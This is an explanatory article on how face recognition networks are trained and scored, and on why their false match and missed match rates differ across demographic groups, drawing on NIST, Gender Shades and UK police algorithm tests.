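# Training-data bias in face recognition: how unrepresentative datasets cause errors for minority groups, and how this differs from prejudice

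## How a face recognition system learns and decides

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to judge whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to identify people in surveillance footage. The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues had human operators mark landmarks on photographs by hand and a computer compare the distances between them. In 2014, researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network, a program that adjusts many layers of arithmetic to fit examples, on photographs of 4,030 people. Over the following decade, suppliers largely replaced their hand-crafted measurements with such networks, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The software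 now learns what makes two faces alike from large collections of photographs, so its judgments depend on whose photographs are included.

### Four tasks

News coverage uses "facial recognition" for at least four different jobs. Detection determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. Labelling (researchers say "classification" or "estimation") guesses a property of the person in a photograph, such as gender, age or mood. Verification decides whether two photographs show the same person. Identification compares a new photograph, the probe, with a stored collection of known faces, the gallery, to find anyone who matches. A gallery can hold the faces of a few dozen banned casino customers or several hundred million licence holders.

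People often confuse gender labelling with face recognition, which has made the argument about bias less clear. Gender-labelling software assigns one of two built-in labels to a single photograph, whereas a recognition system has no built-in notion of any particular person and can only compare photographs. An error rate for labelling is therefore not an error rate for recognition. The best-known study in the area, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), measured how often commercial products got the gender of dark-skinned women wrong. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), the large study of group differences by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka object that *Gender Shades* is widely cited as evidence about recognition, though it did not test recognition. They do accept it as a warning that group membership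 can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces.

### One photograph, start to finish

When a traveller uses an automatic border gate, a camera takes a picture and a detector finds the face in it. The software then aligns the face by locating a few landmarks, rotating and cropping the picture around them, and shrinking the result to a small square. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose method became a standard baseline, uses five facial points and a square of 112 by 112 pixels, far fewer pixels than a phone camera captures. At this size, skin pores are no longer visible, and the small scars and moles that a human examiner could use to tell identical twins apart are often lost too.

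The neural network takes in the square image as roughly 37,600 numbers (112 × 112 pixels in three colours) and converts it to a much shorter list called an embedding, which has 512 numbers in ArcFace. An individual number need not correspond to a feature a person could name, such as the width of the nose. Together, the numbers serve as coordinates. ArcFace scales every embedding to length one, so each face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions.

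The traveller's passport photograph goes through the same network and becomes a second point. If the two points lie in nearly the same direction from the centre of the sphere, the faces are similar. Systems commonly measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. That number, perhaps rescaled by the vendor, is the similarity score. The gate opens if the score is at or above a threshold the operator has set in advance, often on the vendor's advice.

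The National Academies note that one vendor's similarity scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 19,000, and that no standard ties any score to a probability of being right. A score of 95 therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that two photographs show the same person. A low score can mean that the photographs show different people, or that they show the same person but were taken with a bad camera.

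### What training does

The developer first has to find settings for the network, tens of millions of numbers, that place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. To find them, the developer uses a training set, which is a large collection of face photographs, each labeled with the identity of the person in it.

The most direct method is the one that Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used at Google. They trained on triplets: an anchor photograph *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. Writing *f*(*x*) for the embedding of photograph *x*, they wanted every triplet to satisfy

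‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² + α < ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖²

The squared distance from the anchor to another image of the same person (*p*) must be smaller than the squared distance to an image of a stranger (*n*) by at least a margin α, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. Training adjusts the network's settings only when a triplet breaks this rule, moving *p* closer to the anchor and *n* farther away. Most random triplets already satisfy it, so the researchers had to look for strangers who resembled the anchor. They trained the network on between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people.

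ArcFace gets to the same place by a detour. During training the network has an extra final layer, which holds one direction on the sphere for each person in the training set, and the task is to say which of these people a photograph shows. Let θ be the angle between the photograph's embedding and the direction of the right person *y*, and let θⱼ be the angle to each other person *j*. Training then lowers the quantity

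−log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where s is a fixed scale (64) and m is the margin (0.5 radians, about 29 degrees). Without m this would be ordinary classification. The margin is a handicap: the software treats every photograph as if it lay 29 degrees further from its own person than it really does, so being merely nearer to the right person than to anyone else is no longer enough, and the photographs of each person have to bunch up tightly. The angle between a photograph and its own person starts at around 90 degrees, which is chance, and ends at around 30. Margin methods of this family are still in use. *ExpFace* (2025) changes where on the sphere the penalty is largest and otherwise keeps the design.

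After training, Deng and colleagues discard the extra layer, and with it the list of people in the training set. The remaining network turns any face into a point. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) explain in *SphereFace* why this is useful. If everyone the system will ever meet were in the training set ("closed-set" recognition), it could simply sort faces into known names. In practice, the people at the gate are usually not in the training set ("open-set" recognition), so the network has to have learned a general measure of likeness.

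A measure learned on one set of people can work on others because the training task is hard to solve any other way. To separate 85,000 people, the number in one of the ArcFace training sets, across changes in light, angle and age, a network does best to use features that differ between people but stay the same for each person. Those features usually distinguish strangers too, but this isn't guaranteed. Schroff and colleagues criticized earlier classification-based systems because "one has to hope" that their internal features carry over to new faces, and the same criticism seems to apply to their own method. Features that separate the people in the training set may not separate people of a kind the training set hardly contains.

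### Two ways to be wrong, and a third for searches

In verification there are two possible errors. A false match joins two different people, and a false non-match separates two photographs of one person. For a threshold T the rates are

- false match rate: FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or more ÷ all different-person pairs
- false non-match rate: FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs

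The two error rates have different denominators, so one can be very low while the other is high, and a claim that a system is "99% accurate" doesn't make clear which rate is meant. The ten invented comparisons below show the system's decision at three thresholds.

| Pair | Truth | Score | T = 0.40 | T = 0.60 | T = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same person | 0.91 | match | match | match |
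| 2 | same person | 0.84 | match | match | match |
| 3 | same person | 0.77 | match | match | match |
| 4 | same person | 0.66 | match | match | **false non-match** |
| 5 | same person | 0.48 | match | **false non-match** | **false non-match** |
| 6 | different people | 0.71 | **false match** | **false match** | no match |
| 7 | different people | 0.55 | **false match** | no match | no match |
| 8 | different people | 0.42 | **false match** | no match | no match |
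| 9 | different people | 0.30 | no match | no match | no match |
| 10 | different people | 0.18 | no match | no match | no match |
| | | **FMR** | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| | | **FNMR** | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Raising the threshold removes false matches but adds false non-matches. No threshold eliminates both, because pair 6, which shows two different people, scores higher than pairs 4 and 5, which each show the same person. Only a better network or better photographs could separate the two sets of scores. The choice of threshold therefore affects who is harmed by the errors. At a border gate, a false non-match means the traveller has to try again or queue for a human officer, while a false match lets an impostor through.

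Real systems run at much lower rates than these. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm in *FRTE Demographics*, its running table of results, so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, or about one different-person pair in 33,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, at that FMR, the best system of January 2025 missed 0.13% of same-person pairs in NIST's tests on good frontal photographs.

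Searching a gallery makes things worse, since every stored face is another chance to be wrong. As Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, point out, only a fraction of the people whom a real system searches for are in the gallery at all, so it must be able to return nobody. Hence a third rate, the false positive identification rate (FPIR): of all searches for people who are not in the gallery, the share that still return at least one person at or above the threshold. If a search is just N separate comparisons, and if these are independent, then

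FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 0.3% for a gallery of 100 people and about 26% for a gallery of 10,000. This calculation does not apply to some search algorithms, which do not treat a search as a series of separate comparisons. In many systems, however, operators must keep raising the threshold as the gallery grows, which causes more missed matches.

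Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns the most similar faces, say fifty, whether or not the person is in the gallery. Every search for someone who isn't in the gallery therefore returns false candidates, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%. A human reviewer decides whether any of the fifty is the right person.

### Three collections that are easy to confuse

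The network learns from the training set, the finished network searches the gallery, and an evaluator uses the test set to count errors. These three collections usually belong to different organisations, and changing one does not change the other two. If a police force adds a million photographs to its gallery, the network stays the same, because operators do not normally retrain the software on their own data.

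Public debate often confuses the training set with the gallery, the collection of photographs a system searches for a match. Clearview, a company that sells face search to the police, advertises more than 70 billion images. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it more likely that most of these are gallery images, since training on so many would cost a great deal and add little. The same confusion arises over the American Civil Liberties Union's test of Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had left the threshold at its default of 80, when its documentation recommended 99 for police work, and that the mugshot gallery may itself have been skewed. The second point is worth taking seriously, because false matches are far more likely between people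 of the same sex, age and race. A gallery with a surplus of one group will therefore produce extra false matches for that group even if the network treats everyone alike. But this point concerns the gallery, not the photographs Amazon used to train the network.

A high error rate on a minority group barely changes the average if that group is rare in the test set. If the error rate is 10% on 2% of test comparisons and 1% on the rest, the overall rate is 1.18%. Schroff and colleagues held back about a million images for testing and followed good practice by making sure that nobody in them was also in the training set. But they gave the test images the same distribution as the training images, so any group that was rare in one was rare in the other. NIST's test is more informative because Grother and colleagues ran 189 finished algorithms on a separate set of 18.27 million government photographs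 with records of sex, age, and race or country of birth. They trained none of the algorithms and did not try to explain the differences they found, so their results can show that a gap exists but not what caused it.

### Where the fault could lie

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps between demographic groups persist in NIST's results of September 2026. The table of invented scores illustrates how such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. If every different-person pair in one group scored 0.10 higher than in the table, that group's false match rate at the 0.60 threshold would be 40% instead of 20%, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

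Higher scores are usually blamed on the training set, but the camera, detector, choice of threshold, gallery and human reviewer can also affect groups differently, so uneven errors alone do not show which part is responsible. The Federation of American Scientists calls a system biased if it makes more errors on some groups than on the general population. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, use "demographic bias" in much the same way, and say they do not mean deliberate discrimination or any moral judgment. Prejudice ordinarily means an unjustified negative attitude to people as members of a group. It is hard to see how a list of 512 numbers could hold such an attitude, so "prejudiced" may be the wrong word for a system whose errors fall unevenly on groups.

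## Which errors fall on which groups

Public tests have repeatedly found that face recognition software makes more errors on some groups than on others, but which group fares worst depends on the type of error. In one large US test on police mugshots, the software missed fewer matches for Black people than for any other group, but it wrongly matched them to strangers more often than it did white people. Who is harmed also depends on the type of error, and a false match can harm someone who was nowhere near the camera.

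### Wrong labels: *Gender Shades*

The study that made the subject famous measured wrong labels. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product is called Face++). Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so they built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use for skin type, and called types I to III "lighter" and IV to VI "darker". Crossing skin type with gender gave four groups, with these error rates:

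| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would get half of these labels wrong, so an error rate of 34.7% is closer to guessing than to perfect accuracy. Microsoft's overall error rate was about 6%, even though its rate for darker women was 20.8%. Unlike the other products, Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, but it failed on a third of darker women, so testing by skin type alone would have badly understated the problem.

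The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African members alone, who include both lighter and darker people. This check matters because the African and European parliaments may have taken different kinds of photographs, which could have affected the original comparison.

These results are for 2018 products, and at least one company, Microsoft, sharply reduced its errors after retraining. A wrong gender label can harm only the person in the photograph, and it cannot identify them as someone else. Evidence about misidentification has to come from tests of face recognition.

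### Missed matches

NIST's 2019 study used four collections of US government photographs: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and quick pictures taken at border crossings. Grother and colleagues found that the rate of missed matches (false non-matches) varied widely between suppliers' algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%. Within one algorithm, the rates for different groups usually differed by a factor of less than 3, so the choice of algorithm generally affected missed matches more than the group did. The more accurate algorithms also had smaller gaps between groups.

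The groups with the most missed matches differed between mugshots and border photographs. On mugshots, the software missed Asian people and American Indians most often and Black people least often. On border photographs, it missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean most often, particularly older people. Grother and colleagues attributed the reversal to how the photographs are taken. Police take mugshots with a setup designed to work for all races, while border photographs are taken in a few seconds and in poor light. The researchers were also cautious about the mugshot result, because faces age and the time between a person's two pictures may have differed between groups. Women and younger people often had more missed matches too, but there were so many exceptions that the researchers declined to generalize.

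NIST gives two examples of how a camera can create such a gap. Too little light underexposes dark skin (and too much overexposes fair skin), and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. When both photographs were good portraits, missed matches were so rare that the researchers had trouble measuring any difference between groups.

At a gate or on a phone, a missed match is usually a mild nuisance for the user. In a search, it can help the person being searched for. Someone who applies for a second visa under a false name benefits if the software fails to find the first application, and a culprit benefits if it fails to match a crime-scene picture. A higher miss rate for a group therefore burdens its members at the gate but helps some of them in police searches, which harms the victims of the crimes.

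### False matches

The large gaps between groups are in false matches. Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and in some comparisons by more than 100. On the application portraits, West Africans, East Africans and East Asians had the highest rates and Eastern Europeans the lowest. Women had two to five times the rate of men, and children and old people had more false matches than the middle-aged. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate. However, a number of algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. This suggests that training data contributes to the gaps, but does not prove it.

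Results like these depend heavily on how testers choose their pairs. If they pair strangers at random, many pairs will be as different as an old man and a young woman, whom any decent system can tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. NIST now compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using five age groups and five regions.

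NIST used a single threshold for each algorithm, whereas many academic studies adjust the threshold until every group has the same false match rate, and then compare missed matches. That hides the gap in false matches, which is the larger of the two. Hardly any real systems work this way, because equipment such as a border gate can't change its threshold for each person who uses it.

The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results of March 2025 and found that, among the ten best-performing algorithms, the false match rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The rate for women was about 4.6 times the rate for men, and the rate for people over 65 was about 2.9 times the rate for people aged 20 to 35. For the best algorithm, the West African rate was 17.4 times the Eastern European rate. The gap between that algorithm's extreme groups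 was much larger. It falsely matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65 and about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a ratio of 358 before rounding. Even 1 in 15,000 is worse than the overall rate of 1 in 33,000 at which NIST sets the threshold, presumably because strangers from the same group are harder to tell apart than the mixture of pairs behind the overall rate. Such gaps remained in September 2026, as Singal reported.

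*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of NIST slides updated in December 2025, describes the agency's separate test for searches. The test uses 858,098 good portraits to search a gallery of 727,975 border photographs. The threshold is set so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery wrongly return a match. In one highlighted result, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but this explains only a small part of the difference. In another result, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high, although the gallery held fewer than half as many of them as Eastern European women.

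NIST's tables suggest that two people from different groups are perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to produce a false match than two people from the same group. This lets a small group in the gallery suffer most of the errors, as an invented example in the slides demonstrates. Take a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and suppose that the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. Multiplying each rate by the number of possible wrong matches gives

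- for a woman who is not in the gallery: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2
- for a man who is not in the gallery: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

A thousand searches of each kind would produce about 200 false alarms for women and 8 for men, although women are only a fifth of the gallery.

When software compares just two photographs, as when unlocking a phone, a false match harms the owner by letting someone else in. Phones are therefore less secure for groups with high false match rates, and the strangers most likely to unlock them are people of the same sex, age and origin. In a live search, a shop or stadium may throw out a customer who resembles someone on its list. A false match can occasionally benefit the person, as in NIST's example of a casino that mistakes a visitor for a big spender and offers free hospitality. In a criminal investigation, police search a gallery of photographs for an unknown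 culprit, and a false match harms someone else whose photograph is in the gallery. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a misidentification by face recognition. Most of those arrested were Black, and in many of the cases the police had also skipped basic checks.

### Why false matches vary so much more

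Missed matches and false matches have different causes. The software usually misses a match because something has changed between two photographs of the same person, such as the light, the pose or ten years of ageing. Those changes happen to everybody, and a careful photographer can remove many of them. A false match happens when the network represents two strangers' faces as similar. NIST finds group gaps in false matches even in excellent portraits, because similarity scores between strangers are higher overall in some groups than in others.

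A difference in scores between groups can produce a much larger difference in error rates, especially for false matches. If the scores between strangers in the majority group follow a bell curve and the threshold lies four standard deviations above their average, about 1 pair in 31,600 reaches it. If every score between strangers in a minority group is one standard deviation higher, the threshold lies only three standard deviations above that group's average, and about 1 pair in 740 reaches it, a 43-fold increase in the false match rate. Missed matches increase less. If the threshold misses 1% of same-person pairs in the majority group, lowering another group's same-person scores by one standard deviation raises its miss rate to about 9%, a ninefold increase. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, but for most curves of roughly that shape, a given shift multiplies errors more when the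 threshold is further out in the tail. Operators set it very far out for false matches because they want one in tens of thousands or fewer.

An upward shift in all of a group's scores also explains how the group can have both more false matches and fewer missed matches in the mugshots. The shift pushes more pairs of different people above the threshold, along with some same-person pairs that would otherwise have fallen below it. Grother and colleagues mention an earlier study by the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators that found the same pattern in four algorithms for African Americans compared with white Americans.

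Developers have also had little reason to look for differences between groups. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that developers who entered NIST's tests had a major incentive to reduce missed matches overall, and according to the NIST slides, developers do not train their algorithms to equalise false match rates across groups.

### Two tests of British police software

NIST tests hundreds of algorithms, often prototypes, but the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested one that police were using. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which became public in December 2025, evaluates the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database for an unknown suspect's face.

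The testers recruited 401 people through acting agencies and from the police cadets. They used selfies these people took, along with phone, camera and custody-style pictures of them. The gallery contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white people and between women and men. In this test, "Asian" mostly means South Asian. The right person was in the gallery for 3,513 searches. For another 3,914, the testers had removed that person, so anyone the software returned was a wrong match.

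With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, which leaves no room for a difference between groups. The differences appeared once the testers set a threshold:

| Group | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
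| Black women | 9.9% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The 5.5% is an average of two very different rates, almost 10% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9 there were no false matches for any group, but the groups now differed in how often the software missed people. It found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Overall it missed about one person in twelve, compared with one in a hundred at 0.8. British police faced the same trade-off between false matches and missed people when they chose their own threshold.

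The National Physical Laboratory says that false matches put people whose custody photographs are in the gallery at risk, since a false match can make one of them a suspect, but do not harm the unknown person in the probe. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the probe, so the risk to each group depends heavily on whose faces the police search for. The testers set a low threshold of 0.7 and looked at the top candidate in searches that should have returned nobody. When the probes came equally from all six groups, 37% of these wrong candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the testers reweighted the probes to match arrests in England and Wales, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. They concluded that the mix of probes can have a larger effect than the bias of the algorithm.

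The arrest figures in the same document show that Black women and Asian men were overrepresented among the wrong candidates relative to their share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates, and Asian men made up 7% of the arrests but 27% of the wrong candidates. White men, at 29%, were the largest group among the wrong candidates only because the police arrest so many of them; they made up 69% of the arrests.

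The Home Office plans to use an algorithm from the French company Idemia in its new face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) repeats the test with the same 401 people. This time the highest score for a wrong candidate, 3,051, was below the lowest score for a right one, 3,981 (Idemia and Cognitec use different scales). At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software therefore made no missed matches and no false matches in any group.

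Differences between groups reappeared at thresholds outside the range of 3,052 to 3,981. At a threshold of 2,010, which gave false matches in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. At 7,727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. The laboratory's finding that the algorithm is equitable applies to thresholds within that range, on photographs like these.

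### Ratio or difference

The gap between two groups' error rates can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can make the same system's gap look large or small. The Federation of American Scientists gives a simple example. If the error rate is 2% for men and 4% for women, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 2. If a new version halves both rates, the difference falls to 1 percentage point, and the supplier can truthfully say it has halved the gap, even though the error rate for women is still twice the rate for men.

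The Cognitec results are more instructive, because there the two measures move in opposite directions:

| Threshold | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 4.8 | 56.7 points |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 12 | 35.3 points |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | about 99 | 9.8 points |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | undefined | 1.2 points |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined | 0 points |

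Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 makes the system far less fair as measured by the ratio, but fairer as measured by the difference. The difference is what matters here for the people in the gallery, because the higher threshold spares Black women about 62 false matches in every 100 searches that should have returned nobody, and white women about 15. A ratio of 99 is still useful to the operator because it means that almost all of the remaining errors fall on one group.

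The ratio between two groups' error rates can mislead when both rates are very low. If a system makes one mistake in a billion comparisons for one group and two in a billion for another, the ratio is 2, but nobody would notice the difference. However, even a tiny error rate can produce many errors if the system makes enough comparisons. In its slides, NIST gives the example of a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 cheats, at a false match rate of one in a million. The casino should expect 10,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 false alarms a day. If the visitors and the cheats all came from a group with 23 times that rate, it should expect about 115.

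The Federation of American Scientists argues that the ratio between groups' error rates matters even where the absolute difference is small. Testers can measure groups properly only on good photographs, where errors are rare, but the police often work with poor ones, where errors are common. A large ratio in testing may therefore become a large difference in police use. This is plausible, and the federation cites some evidence that gaps widen as the task gets harder. NIST is more cautious, saying that poor photographs may widen or narrow the gap in false matches, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully established which algorithms have which effect.

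Choosing a measure is harder with more than two groups. NIST's table includes the ratio of the worst rate to the best, the ratio of the worst to the geometric mean of all groups, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The first two can't be calculated when a group has no errors, like the white men at 0.8 in the Cognitec test. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single measure that can reliably assess demographic bias.

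### The industry's case and the limits of the tests

Suppliers argue that the best systems no longer have gaps between groups large enough to matter. In an announcement carried by HSToday, Idemia said that its algorithm had the most even false match rates across groups among the 100 most accurate algorithms in a NIST test, and that its rate "hardly differs" between them. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported top results again in NIST's search test that August, although a highly accurate algorithm can still make more errors for some groups than for others. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his firm sees racial groups differ by a factor of about 1.5.

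Independent tests support part of this. As early as 2019, Grother and colleagues could detect no group difference in false matches for some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. One of the NEC algorithms in this group was also, on many measures, the most accurate they had tested. They attribute the lack of a difference to the rest of the gallery, which software can use in a search but not in a single comparison. If a face scores unusually high against hundreds of strangers, the software could in principle discount its high scores. A phone or a passport gate compares only two photographs, so finding no group difference in searches does not show that there is none on these devices.

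The gaps are not fixed and may respond to effort. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had sent NIST at least four versions of their software. The ratios by region, sex and age all tended to fall over time for Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, while those of the Chinese company SenseTime rose and the other companies had mixed records. These results reflect well on particular products but not on the industry as a whole, because the top ten averaged a 23-fold gap in 2025. A buyer therefore has to check how large the gaps are in the product on offer.

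There is clearly a large gap, but its size is uncertain, and some of the measured gap may come from the tests. Error rates for small groups are noisy, and dividing one noisy rate by another makes the noise worse. In the Cognitec test, the 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true figure could easily be from 5% to 15%. The 0.04% for white people probably reflects a single false match in about 1,600 searches. Dividing the 5.5% for Black people by it gives a ratio of 137, which one more false match among white people would have roughly halved.

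Random variation can also make a system look better than it is. The National Physical Laboratory counts a difference as equitable if it is not statistically significant, and by that rule the threefold gap between Black and white women at Idemia's lower threshold passes. With only 60 Black women in the test, a real gap of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Even the result with no errors rests on only about 600 searches, roughly ten per woman, and is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.5%. The true rate could be higher still, because ten photographs of one woman are not ten independent trials.

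Photographs filed under the wrong name can also distort the measured error rates. Grother, the lead author of the 2019 study, points out in a set of slides that some high scores between supposedly different people come from one person with two identities on file, and others from twins and siblings. The federation suggests that such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records than in others. They should matter most in search tests. If 1 in 500 people who are supposedly absent from a gallery is really there under another name, a perfect algorithm will show a false positive rate of 0.2%, the rate at which NIST sets its threshold. They should matter less when records are paired at random, because the two records will seldom belong to the same person. Twins cannot explain much of the pattern either. By Grother's figures, they make up about 1.2% of people in East Asia and 3.1% in the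 United States, yet East Asians are among the groups with high false match rates.

NIST has no record of ethnicity for most of its photographs, so it uses country of birth instead, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents. "West African" covers Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples, and a Black American may differ from all of them. Photographs from different countries may also differ in camera and lighting. The US mugshots provide a check because their records include race. False match rates in the mugshots were also higher for Black, Asian and American Indian people, though the order of the groups varied with sex and algorithm.

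The largest uncertainty is how error rates differ between groups on the kinds of photographs that lead to arrests. NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, and the British tests used sharp images with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the best mugshot algorithm's miss rate rises from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 30 when it compares a kiosk picture with a visa photograph. Kiosk pictures are still much better than most surveillance footage. Nobody has a large collection of bad photographs with reliable names and group labels, so these differences remain largely unmeasured.

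## What makes a dataset unrepresentative

Whether a dataset is biased depends on the population of use, meaning the people whose faces the system will process. Fifty thousand Japanese faces make a sensible training set for a face recognition system at an office in Osaka, but a poor one for a system at an airport in Lagos. A claim of bias must therefore specify the population of use, the characteristics that matter, such as sex, age or race, and the standard that each group's share or number should meet. A dataset is biased if it does not meet that standard for that population.

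### Three standards

In statistics, a sample represents a population if it contains the key characteristics in similar proportions, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The white paper adds that nobody can demonstrate this when the make-up of the population is unknown. A police force has this problem because it can't know whose faces will appear in next year's crime-scene pictures, whereas a passport office can look up who holds passports.

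Some researchers also call a dataset "representative" when every group has an equal share. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) cites Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who coined "user-representative sets" for datasets that represent every subgroup of users equally, even if collectors must oversample the small ones. The purpose of equal shares is perhaps to meet a third standard, coverage, which means having enough examples of every group for a network to learn from. It is clearer to call a dataset "representative" when its shares match the population's and "balanced" when they are equal.

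Suppose that 90% of the travellers at an airport belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that a network needs photographs of at least 2,000 people from a group to learn to tell its members apart. (The 2,000 is invented. Nobody knows the real number, which presumably depends on the network, the photographs and the group.) Five possible training sets compare as follows:

| People from group A | People from group B | Representative? | Balanced? | Enough of each? |
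|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,000 | yes | no | no |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | no | yes | yes |
| 500 | 500 | no | yes | no |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | yes | no | yes |
| 9,900 | 100 | no | no | no |

The 9,000/1,000 set matches the airport's proportions but has too few people from group B. Collecting ten times as many people in the same proportions would fix that. The 500/500 set is balanced but too small for either group. Coverage most directly affects whether a network can learn a group's faces, but percentages alone don't show whether a dataset has it. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), a survey of how machine-learning papers use the idea of representativeness, found that in some papers, researchers assert that their data are representative without checking.

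Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, score datasets in two ways:

- inclusivity = the average, over age, gender and race, of (groups present ÷ groups expected)
- diversity = share of the smallest group ÷ share of the largest group

If group is the only attribute, the 9,000/1,000 set scores 1 for inclusivity and 0.11 for diversity. Neither score measures coverage, since a single photograph is enough for a group to count as present and the 500/500 set scores a perfect 1 for diversity. One strength of the diversity score is that Bahiru and colleagues calculate it over combinations of age, gender and race. A training set of 5,000 darker-skinned men and 5,000 lighter-skinned women has equal shares by sex and by skin type but contains no darker-skinned women, the group on which the products in *Gender Shades* did worst.

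### Famous faces from the web

The easiest way to get several named photographs of each person is to collect pictures of famous people from the web. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection, came from Yahoo news stories whose captions named the people shown. It has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, according to *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023), and the Federation of American Scientists reports that 77.5% of the images show men. The collectors took whoever was in the news, so this imbalance could arise without anyone preferring men. They also used an automatic detector to find the faces, so any face it missed never entered the collection. If it missed some groups more often than others, that would have added another skew.

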